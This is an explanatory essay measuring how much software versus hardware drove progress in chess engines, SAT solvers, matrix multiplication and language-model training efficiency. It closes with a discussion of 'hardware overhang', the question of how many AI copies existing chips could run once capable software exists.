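A full comparison tests an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine, which takes four runs. Running the new program on the old machine shows what software alone achieved. Running the old program on the new machine shows the same for hardware. The two gains may not add up to the total, because some new programs outperform old ones only on a fast machine.

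Testers can report the result as a difference in score or as a ratio of computing power. The ratio is more useful here because it shows how much hardware a better program can replace. Testers find it by slowing down the better program, or giving the worse one more time, until the two perform equally well.

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered between $1,000 and $10,000 for a convincing experiment of this kind on chess programs. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* explains that he wanted to learn how easy it is to improve software.

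### Chess on a 1994 desktop computer

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated d points above an opponent scores on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, used these ratings to find the slowest computer on which Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, would match Garry Kasparov:

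1. Stockfish played about 10,000 games against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs. Hippke slowed it by limiting the number of positions it could search.
2. The results gave a rating for each limit.
3. Speed tests on old processors showed how many positions each could search in tournament time, so Hippke could match every rating to a machine and a year.

Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). An Intel 486 processor from 1994 runs at 70 MIPS. A desktop computer could therefore have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him, if anyone had known how to write the program.

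The shape of Hippke's curve is doubtful. By the published figures, each halving of speed cost about 80 points on fast machines and only about 30 on slow ones, while later tests found that the loss grows as machines get slower. Houdini 3, a strong program from 2013, shows the usual pattern:

| Positions searched per move | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 points |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 points |
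| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 points |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 points |

The Houdini data still support the main result. If the program's rating at 4 million positions was about 3,200, it needed roughly 370,000 positions per move to reach 2,850. With three minutes per move, that is about 2,000 positions a second. Stockfish searches about 1,000 positions a second on a 386 from 1989 and 6,000 on a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995, so a fast 486 would have been enough to reach that rating.

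Hippke estimates the unused potential at two to three orders of magnitude, or slightly more than ten years. Rating lists support the estimate in years, since AI Impacts reports that the best program's rating first passed the best human's in 2006, 12 years after the 486 came out. Average device performance grew 49% a year in that era, or 120-fold over 12 years, which is near the lower end of Hippke's range.

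AI Impacts also notes that Deep Blue's victory does not prove it had a higher rating than Kasparov. Computers' ratings come mostly from games against other computers, so they may not match the human scale exactly. But at this level an error of 100 points changes the required computing power by a factor of less than two.

### How a program saves a thousandfold

If a chess program follows b moves from each position, looking d half-moves ahead means examining about b^d positions. For older programs b was around 5.5. If better rules for discarding bad moves lowered b to 2.5, a number chosen for illustration, looking 12 half-moves ahead would take about 60,000 positions instead of 770 million, almost 13,000 times fewer. Looking four half-moves ahead would take only 23 times fewer.

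Better algorithms often save more computation on larger problems, and slow computers can handle only small ones. This may be why Hippke found that modern software has a smaller advantage on computers from the 386 era. Hippke expects that even future programs will reduce the computation needed by less than a factor of 1,000 on machines as slow as a 486.

An older comparison gives a similar gain. Muehlhauser and Salamon report that Deep Blue matched Kasparov in 1997 with about 1.5 trillion instructions per second, and that Deep Junior did so in 2003 with 15 billion, a hundredth as many. Both numbers are rough. Moravec's figure for Deep Blue was twice as high, and much of its power came from custom chess chips, which do not execute ordinary instructions. Deep Junior also drew its match, 3–3, and six games determine a rating only to within about 200 points, which by itself corresponds to a factor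 of three or four in computing power.

Stockfish on the 486 needed about 1/220 as much computing power as Deep Junior. Stockfish came out 13 years later, so the computing power needed fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

### An old chess program on a new machine

Hippke (2021) then tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The first attempt matched Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a modern version of Stockfish on the same computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that it was better but not by how much.

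Hippke's comparison worked with a smaller gap between versions, using Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to play equally well. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Giving the older version eight times as much computing power raised its rating by 189 points.

Hippke compared those 189 points with the gap between the two versions, which is 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, and concluded that hardware explains 30% to 50% of the progress. This calculation understates the role of software. Both gaps come from games in which the two versions had similar hardware, so software accounts for all of each gap, and the gain from hardware comes on top. Hardware's share of the total is

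189 / (189 + 379) = 33%

189 / (189 + 631) = 23%

Counting doublings of computing power gives a similar answer without relying on ratings. Hardware contributed three doublings (8-fold) and software five (32-fold), so hardware's share is 3/8, or 38%. Hippke tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less, and longer games might give a different split.

In a later comment on the experiment, Hippke notes that the share for chess depends on the length of the period, because each further doubling of hardware adds fewer points. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power, and finds that steady improvement in these fields requires exponential growth in that power. These shares are higher than Hippke's. Hardware and software improved together, so their effects are hard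 to separate in a historical record. Swapping programs between old and new machines gives better evidence where someone has done it.

### Logic problems on a computer from 1999

SAT problems ask whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a long list of logical conditions. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to check chip designs, for example. For *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old and three new solvers on both a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 Xeon. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

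| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer solved 94 problems, compared with 80 for old software on the new computer. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers solved it, the two sides tie at 124.

In the bottom right corner of the table, the baseline is 53 solved problems. New hardware alone adds 27 and new software alone adds 41, but together they add 138, so half of the improvement appears only when both are new. If we average each one's contribution with and without the other, hardware accounts for 45% of the total gain and software for 55%. The true combined gain may be larger, because the new solvers on the new machine solved almost all the available problems.

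Individual solvers varied much more than the averages. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, did best on the new computer but came last of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers tuned it closely to modern hardware.

The choice of problems probably favoured new software, because the set dates from around 2012 and developers have often used it to tune their solvers. The tests also put hardware at a disadvantage, because each solver ran on a single processor core with at most 512 megabytes of memory, leaving most of the 2019 machine's resources unused. The number of problems solved is not a measure of speed. Solving twice as many may require a machine hundreds of times as fast, since the remaining problems are much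 harder.

### The same arithmetic, 50,000 times faster

In a widely quoted 2020 paper in *Science*, Charles Leiserson and colleagues argued for better software. They multiplied two matrices (square tables of numbers) with 4,096 rows each, first with a few lines of Python and then with more and more carefully written versions of the program. Mytton reports in *Paper notes* that switching to the language C made the program 47 times as fast, and that all the changes together, including the switch to C, made it 62,806 times as fast.

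Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, gives timings for every stage of a version taught at MIT, in which the total is about 53,000-fold:

| Version | Seconds | Gain from this stage | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 0.0008% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 times | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 times | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 times | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation | 55 | 3.3 times | 0.3% |
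| All 18 processor cores | 3.0 | 18 times | 5.4% |
| Work divided into blocks | 1.3 | 2.3 times | 13% |
| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 times | 23% |
| Vector instructions, written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 times | 42% |

Python is slow because an interpreter reads and decodes each statement every time it runs, while a C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. The next gain comes from changing the order in which the program reads memory. A processor fetches numbers in groups of eight neighbours, but the original program moves down the columns of one matrix, so it uses only one number from each group before fetching the next. Chen (2025) explains in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* that reordering the loops makes the program move along rows instead, which cuts the share of requests that miss the processor's fast memory from 7.7%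 to 1.0%.

Dividing the matrices into blocks lets the program reuse numbers while they are still in fast memory. Vector instructions then process several numbers at once.

Every version performs the same arithmetic, 2 × 4,096^3 or about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, so all of the gain comes from using the processor better. This reduces the kind of waste that utilisation measures. A version running at 42% of the processor's peak speed could become at most 2.4 times faster.

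The starting point also exaggerates the gain. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) says Python is "completely unsuited" to the task. Few people who multiply large matrices write the loops themselves. They call a library such as Intel's, which took 0.41 seconds here. Schardl later measured 0.30 seconds when a program used the library repeatedly. AI programs written in Python call similar libraries, and the best-documented large training runs reached 35% to 55% of peak speed. Leiserson himself says in MIT CSAIL's *Charles Leiserson Project 5* that most applications will not see gains of this size.

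Much of this gain would also disappear on an old computer. A processor from the early 1990s had one core and no vector instructions. Without the stages that require multiple cores or vector instructions, the total gain falls by a factor of about 60, to roughly 900-fold.

Old code does not automatically run much faster on new machines either. Schardl moved the block version to a newer server with 5.5 times the peak speed, and the time fell only from 1.30 to 1.09 seconds. Rewriting the innermost part for the new processor cut the time to 0.05 seconds. Someone who tested only the old code would have concluded that the hardware had barely improved.

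### Why a better exponent may not help

Better algorithms can also reduce the amount of arithmetic. The ordinary method multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* explains that this helps with larger matrices because the entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices. A program can therefore apply the method to blocks, then to blocks within those blocks. For n-by-n matrices with n = 2^k, this reduces the number of multiplications from 8^k, or n^3, to 7^k, or about n^2.81.

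The matrix multiplication exponent is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. By 2024 mathematicians had shown that it was at most about 2.371, and many expected it to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4, along with a version of the result for the proof checker Lean, as described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). An OpenAI proof from October had already shown that the exponent was at most 9/4, but it did not construct a method. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit one.

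For 4,096 rows, n^3 is 69 billion and n^(9/4) is 134 million, which is 512 times smaller. But no known program can multiply these matrices 512 times as fast. The exponent describes how the work grows with n and ignores any constant factor. A method that needs c × n^(9/4) operations beats one that needs n^3 only if

n > c^(4/3)

If c were a million, a value invented for illustration, the matrices would need more than 100 million rows. At two bytes per number, each matrix would take 20 petabytes.

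Strassen's method has a much smaller constant, but it also gains little at practical sizes. Applying the trick once saves an eighth of the multiplications, and applying it twice saves 23%. Programmers in the discussion *Asymptotically faster matrix-multiplication algorithms* report that speedups above 10% require matrices with a few thousand rows, and speedups above 20% require about 10,000. The extra additions do little arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory, and rounding errors grow. According to Communications of the ACM, most programs for multiplying full matrices still use other methods. On AI chips, circuits such as Nvidia's Tensor Cores carry out the ordinary method on small blocks and cannot perform Strassen's extra additions as quickly.

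OpenAI's proof is more useful as a limit. According to Maier, it shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions at every size. For matrices with 4,096 rows, that is 67 million, about a thousandth of what the ordinary method uses, so no method can reduce that number by more than about a thousandfold. Researchers have no such limit for most tasks. The proof does not limit AI in the same way, because a better AI model could use smaller matrices or fewer of them.

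### What carries over to AI

Hippke infers from chess that future algorithms will make 100 to 1,000 times better use of today's hardware. Chess shows that such gains are possible, but programmers found the improvements one by one, and the program that showed what the 486 could do appeared 22 years after the processor. Over that period, the gain averages 1.2 to 1.4 times a year, and it would have been a sudden jump only for someone who already had the finished program in 1994.

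Chess may also be a poor guide. Christiano chose it for its long history and clear ratings, though he did not consider it the field most relevant to future AI. A reply to his proposal objected that a long history implies unusually slow progress. The gains in SAT solving were smaller relative to hardware and varied greatly between programs. Measuring how quickly AI models become more efficient requires tests on AI models.

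The new programs are also partly a result of new hardware. Programmers in 1994 could have run Stockfish, but they would have struggled to develop it. Its developers test proposed changes in many thousands of games on volunteers' computers, and it takes roughly 60,000 games to distinguish an improvement of two rating points from luck. At a minute each, those games would take six weeks on one of the 100,000-MIPS computers in Hippke's comparison, and about 170 years on a 486 that searches the same number of positions.

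This matters more for neural networks, because training one takes far more computation than running it. They also lose more performance on old machines. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built around a neural network, reaches a rating of about 3,000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needs about half as much computing power for the same rating. Larger networks may not fit in an old computer's memory.

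A small language model shows the difference between running and training. With a billion parameters at half a byte each, it takes up 500 megabytes, which fits into the 1.5 gigabytes of the Pentium III that Fichte and colleagues used. At two operations per parameter, and with a processor that completes one operation per cycle, or 467 million a second, each token takes

2 × 10^9 / (4.67 × 10^8) = 4.3 seconds

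Training the model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 operations, which would take the same processor about 400,000 years. A supercomputer with 3 million MIPS, among the fastest of 1998, would have taken more than 60 years. The 1999 computer could have run the model slowly, but nobody then had the hardware to train it.

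## Measuring how much less computing AI models need each year

The computation needed to train a language model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly three to ten each year. If it falls threefold a year, then after three years a fixed set of chips could do training work that would have needed 27 times as many chips at the start, or 216 times as many if it falls sixfold a year. The rate is very uncertain, partly because some of the measured progress may depend on developers using more and more computation.

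### What counts as a gain

The gain in algorithmic efficiency is the computation an old method needs to reach a given test score divided by the computation a new method needs to reach the same score. Effective compute is the computation a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency gain since a base year. For example, a developer who uses five times as much computation as in the base year, with methods three times as efficient, has 15 times the effective compute.

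DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 with less than a tenth of the computation Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. By the formula 6ND, training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10^25 for the Llama model. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), V3 was the best open model of its time, so it outperformed the Llama model despite using less computation.

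People usually call such gains algorithmic progress. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that "software progress" would be more accurate, because better training data also reduce the computation a model needs.

### Computation needed for a fixed score

The simplest method is to choose a score, find the model that reached it with the least computation at each date, and measure how fast that amount fell. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of 44^(1/7) ≈ 1.7 per year. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computation needed for image recognition halved every nine months, which is a factor of 2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5 per year.

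For language models, the same method gives much higher rates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the computing needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI calls this "catch-up" progress because it measures how much computing later models need to reach a level that others have already reached.

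When there are few models to compare, a single pair can produce an absurd estimate of annual progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computation. If computation fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. But the two companies had different methods at the same time, so the gap between their models doesn't measure a month of progress.

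### A fitted equation

Researchers can use more of the data by fitting an equation in which performance depends on both computation and time. In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this for language models released between 2012 and 2023, and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, for which Epoch AI now gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. The study covers only pretraining, and Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that dozens of equations gave widely varying estimates.

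Most tests soon become too easy to distinguish the best models, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 tests into one scale before estimating progress:

1. They gave each model an ability a and each test a difficulty d and a slope s, and fitted them to 1,324 scores from 179 models:

   score = σ(s × (a − d))

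   Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%.
2. They looked at families of models that share the same methods and data but differ in size. Within a family, ability rises with training computation C:

   a = k ln C + b

   Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, so ten times the computation adds 0.39 to ability.
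3. With k fixed, any rise in b must come from better software. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year.
4. The computation needed for a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

   e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9

This is the source of the estimate of sixfold progress a year. The estimate depends heavily on k, which measures how much computation adds to ability and for which there is little data. When k is lower, software has to explain more of the improvement. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which gives fourfold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives twentyfold. Including the statistical error for each family widens the range to between no progress and fiftyfold.

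Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a different equation, with separate terms for computation, release period and company. They fitted it to the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For the same score, models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, needed 7.5 times less computation than those from the first, October 2022 to September 2023. The midpoints of these periods are 1.6 years apart, so the computation needed fell by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

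### The falling price of a fixed score

The third method starts from what customers pay to run finished models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated what it cost to run each model on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. They then fitted

log(price) = β0 + β1 × performance + β2 × time

where β2 shows how fast the price falls for a fixed score. To get from prices to algorithms, they restricted the sample to open models. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They also dropped any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. For the rest, the price fell 4.6-fold a year.

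Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying by 0.7, which gives 3.22 times a year, with a 90% range of 1.54 to 6.75. But the hardware trend they cite is a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, so they should have divided by 1.3, which gives 3.5, a small difference compared with the range.

The choice of models affects the result far more. When the sample includes all open models, even those that were worse and more expensive than earlier ones, the adjusted figure is 0.85, which means algorithms got slightly worse. The narrower sample better shows what is possible, because customers can ignore bad models, but it has only 35 data points.

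### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Method | Yearly reduction | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | Fixed score | 1.7 times | |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | Fitted equation | 2.5 times | |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, language, 2024 | Fitted equation | 2.8 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Fitted equation | 3.5 times | |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted equation | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
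| MIRI | Fixed score | | 16 to 60 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three of the published figures agree closely: the 2024 estimate, the price estimate and a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the first concerns training and the second concerns running a finished model. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training computation. A method that cuts training computation sixfold should therefore shrink the model, and the cost of running it, by only √6, or 2.4 times. A 3.2-fold yearly fall in running costs is faster than that, so the two estimates don't conflict, even though 3.2 is much lower than 6. Prices also fall when operators use their chips better, so multiplying the price estimate by gains in utilisation would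 count some progress twice.

The estimates also cover different periods. The 2024 study ends before companies began to train models to reason at length. Epoch AI estimates that this training brought roughly a tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ability of the best models rose by 0.35 a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards.

Differences between companies distort all the training estimates. Mertens and colleagues find that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same score. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much as one at the 90th. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine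 times slower.

Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, now guesses that the true rate is about tenfold a year once later training stages are included, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Too little public data exists on those stages to measure their contribution properly.

### Anthropic's figures

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, many took far less and outsiders tend to overestimate the figure.

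By comparison, Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025. A Claude model that equalled it with less than 10^26 would show a gain of at least fivefold in about a year, though this again compares two companies. According to the first post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" still allows the largest models to exceed 10^26.

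The overestimates also affect the other methods. Researchers who measure progress in training rely on outside estimates of computation. If those estimates are too high for recent models, efficiency has improved more than the researchers calculated.

Mertens and colleagues seem to contradict Kaplan. They attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to computation. Their data end in March 2025, so they cannot settle what happened in 2026. Their comparison also runs from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, over which they estimate that computation grew almost 5,000-fold, although OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. At the usual fivefold a year, computation grows only about 14-fold in 1.6 years. With their own 7.5-fold gain in efficiency, computation would then account for

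ln 14 / (ln 14 + ln 7.5) = 57%

of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues' results imply a similar split. The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year, of which software contributed about 0.30, or 54%. Up to 2025, then, computation and software probably contributed about equally. Software could well have dominated since, at least at Anthropic, if its models improved while their training computation stayed below 10^26.

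### A year behind on one graphics card

Epoch AI also found that the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail the best models overall by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA and MMLU. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 64 billion parameters at half a byte each, while the model Kimi K2.6 has a trillion.

This is good evidence that the hardware needed to run a model of fixed ability shrinks quickly. It is weaker evidence about training, because small models often learn from the output of larger ones (distillation), and someone has to train the larger ones first. Developers can also prepare small models for well-known tests, so the lag may be longer in ordinary use.

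### What a fixed set of chips gains in three years

If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, the same chips can do g^3 times as much after three years. Suppose 100,000 H100s run at 40% of their 16-bit peak. A training run the size of Grok 4's then takes

5 × 10^26 / (10^5 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14) = 1.26 × 10^7 seconds, or 146 days

| Yearly reduction | Gain in three years | Time for the same result |
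|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 146 days |
| 3 times | 27 | 5.4 days |
| 6 times | 216 | 16 hours |

For comparison, the world's stock of AI chips would grow 18-fold in three years at the 2.6-fold yearly rate projected for 2026. Even the lower rate of software progress is faster. But small errors in the yearly rate become large ones over three years. The 90% range from prices, 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold a year, gives a three-year gain of anywhere from 4-fold to 310-fold.

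A developer would normally use the gain to train a better model rather than to repeat an old one. On Ho and colleagues' ability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If software progress on fixed chips were threefold a year, three years would bring a 27-fold gain, which adds 0.168 × ln 27, or 0.55, to ability. That is about half the distance between the two models. At sixfold a year, the gain would be 216-fold and would add 0.90, or 86% of the distance.

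A model with a given ability would also take less computation to run. If model size is proportional to the square root of training computation, the same chips could run about 5 or 15 times as many copies.

### The objection from scale

All of this assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small modern transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and removed improvements one at a time to see how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements each cut the computation needed by less than half. Together with the switch from LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives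 a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

The researchers then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. This happens when the error falls faster with computation under the new method. If the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^(−p) for the old method and C^(−q) for the new one, the old method needs more computation by a factor proportional to

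C^(q/p − 1)

When q is larger than p, this factor grows as developers use more computation. But when the researchers removed the improvements made to transformers since 2017, the exponent hardly changed, so those improvements save about the same proportion of computation at any size.

The Chinchilla law brought a second gain that depends on scale. An earlier rule, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, prescribed too little data for large models. This mistake wasted little computing power in small training runs but more in large ones.

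Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to a typical large run in 2023, of 1.3 × 10^22 operations:

| Change | Gain by 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| From the 2020 rule to Chinchilla | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total corresponds to a 2.1-fold gain each year, compared with 2.8-fold in the 2024 study. At 10^16 operations, the gain over about a decade may have been only twentyfold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

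Even if nobody invents anything new, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year because developers use more computation. The same models would show no progress if they were compared with an ordinary transformer instead. Someone who cannot add chips does not get this part of the gain.

The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the result for 2023 lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Researchers have also spent far less effort finding the best settings for large LSTMs, so the LSTMs' disadvantage may be exaggerated.

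### How much the objection lowers the estimates

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts that some gains depend on scale but thinks this affects yearly estimates only slightly. He illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 operations, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. For someone with fixed chips, the right test is to run the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold.

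The two figures are close because computation grew only threefold between the measurements. The transformer looks so much better than the LSTM because developers had years to increase computation after the transformer was invented. Still, over three years, annual progress of 3.3-fold gives a 37-fold gain, while 2.5-fold gives a 16-fold gain. Davidson is also guessing how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish both figures.

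*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another possible reply. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If computation stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that help at a fixed size. This is plausible, but we have no example of a leading developer whose computation stopped growing. In the paper's extreme model of the opposite case, better algorithms stop helping altogether once they outgrow the available computation.

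Anthropic's figures are the best evidence against the extreme case. Its models kept improving in 2026 while most of them stayed below 10^26 operations, which means that much of the gain cannot have come from larger training runs. The figures do not show that a small developer could have achieved the same gains with 10^22 operations.

### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Millidge writes from experience and acknowledges giving no detailed evidence, but there is some elsewhere. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and model-written text, and the data company Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of datasets. Its creators claim a tenfold gain in efficiency for their best dataset,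 but most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

A reduction in the computing a model needs is equally useful to the owner of a fixed set of chips whether it comes from better data or a better algorithm. But a better algorithm can be quicker and cheaper for others to obtain, because a developer can copy a published one in days, while good data may require paid experts or a stronger model to write it.

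That stronger model also uses computation that the usual figures leave out. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and took only 3% as much computation to train. Counted alone, it shows a gain of more than thirtyfold, but making it required the original model. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models they knew to be distilled. Including them changes the estimate only from sixfold to fivefold a year, so known distillation does not explain the fast progress. But companies often do not disclose whether they used distillation, and some of the models Ho and colleagues kept may have learned from larger ones.

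## Judging what spare hardware would do once the software exists

If software that could do any mental work a person does appeared tomorrow, existing chips could run many copies of it. Estimates based on the human brain suggest that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run between 400,000 and 4 billion copies. An estimate based on how much text the newest of those chips can generate gives 14 million to 570 million copies, but of a model much less capable than a person. This situation, called a hardware overhang, could make the arrival of advanced AI abrupt, because nobody would have to wait for new factories.

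### The argument of 2010

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made the argument in an October 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer*. They assumed that an AI system becomes more effective in proportion to the hardware it has, because its owner can run it faster, make it larger or run more copies.

If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build a human-level AI as soon as they can afford a computer just powerful enough, probably one of the largest in the world. They will have little left over for a second copy, so the number of copies can grow only as fast as they add hardware.

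If software is the bottleneck for AI, computers keep improving for years after they are powerful enough to run it, while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once researchers find those ideas, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or very fast ones. So the harder people think the software is to create, the later and more suddenly they should expect AI to arrive. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently that AI would arrive both late and gradually.

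The effect of a delay is easy to calculate. If the world has enough computing power for one system L years before the software exists, and that power grows by a factor of h each year, the number of copies on the first day is

h^L

At the 2.6-fold growth projected for 2026, a delay of five years allows about 120 copies and a delay of ten years about 14,000.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. Chips in use count under this definition if their owners can divert them from other work. In the opposite case, the first systems are expensive and therefore rare. Muehlhauser and Salamon called such a surplus a "computing overhang" in 2012, and added that AI systems could soon outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times as fast.

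The argument depends on one system needing a fixed amount of hardware, and this is its main weakness. A developer with worse methods can often get the same result by using more computation. If that remains true up to human-level AI, the company with the largest cluster will get there first, with inefficient software that it can barely afford to run. A large overhang requires a missing idea that no affordable amount of computation can replace. Sandberg and Shulman thought such ideas were likely.

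### Other uses of the word

Some writers use "overhang" for room to spend more on training. The computation used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while a dollar buys only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much each year, so most of the growth came from bigger budgets. A company that has spent a hundredth of what it can afford can make its next run a hundred times larger without waiting for better chips. This could cause a jump in ability, but we couldn't infer from its size how many copies of the new model the world could run.

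OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI systems can do and the value most people and businesses get from them. Customers could narrow that gap with the models they already have. Hippke's chess experiments instead measured how much more an old computer could have done with better programs.

### Dividing by the brain

The oldest way to count copies is to divide the world's computing power by an estimate for one brain. The most thorough estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

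1. **Count the signals between brain cells.** The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each receives a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, imitating them takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
2. **Scale up from a part.** Moravec did this with the retina, and others have used the visual cortex, whose work image-recognition programs can partly reproduce.
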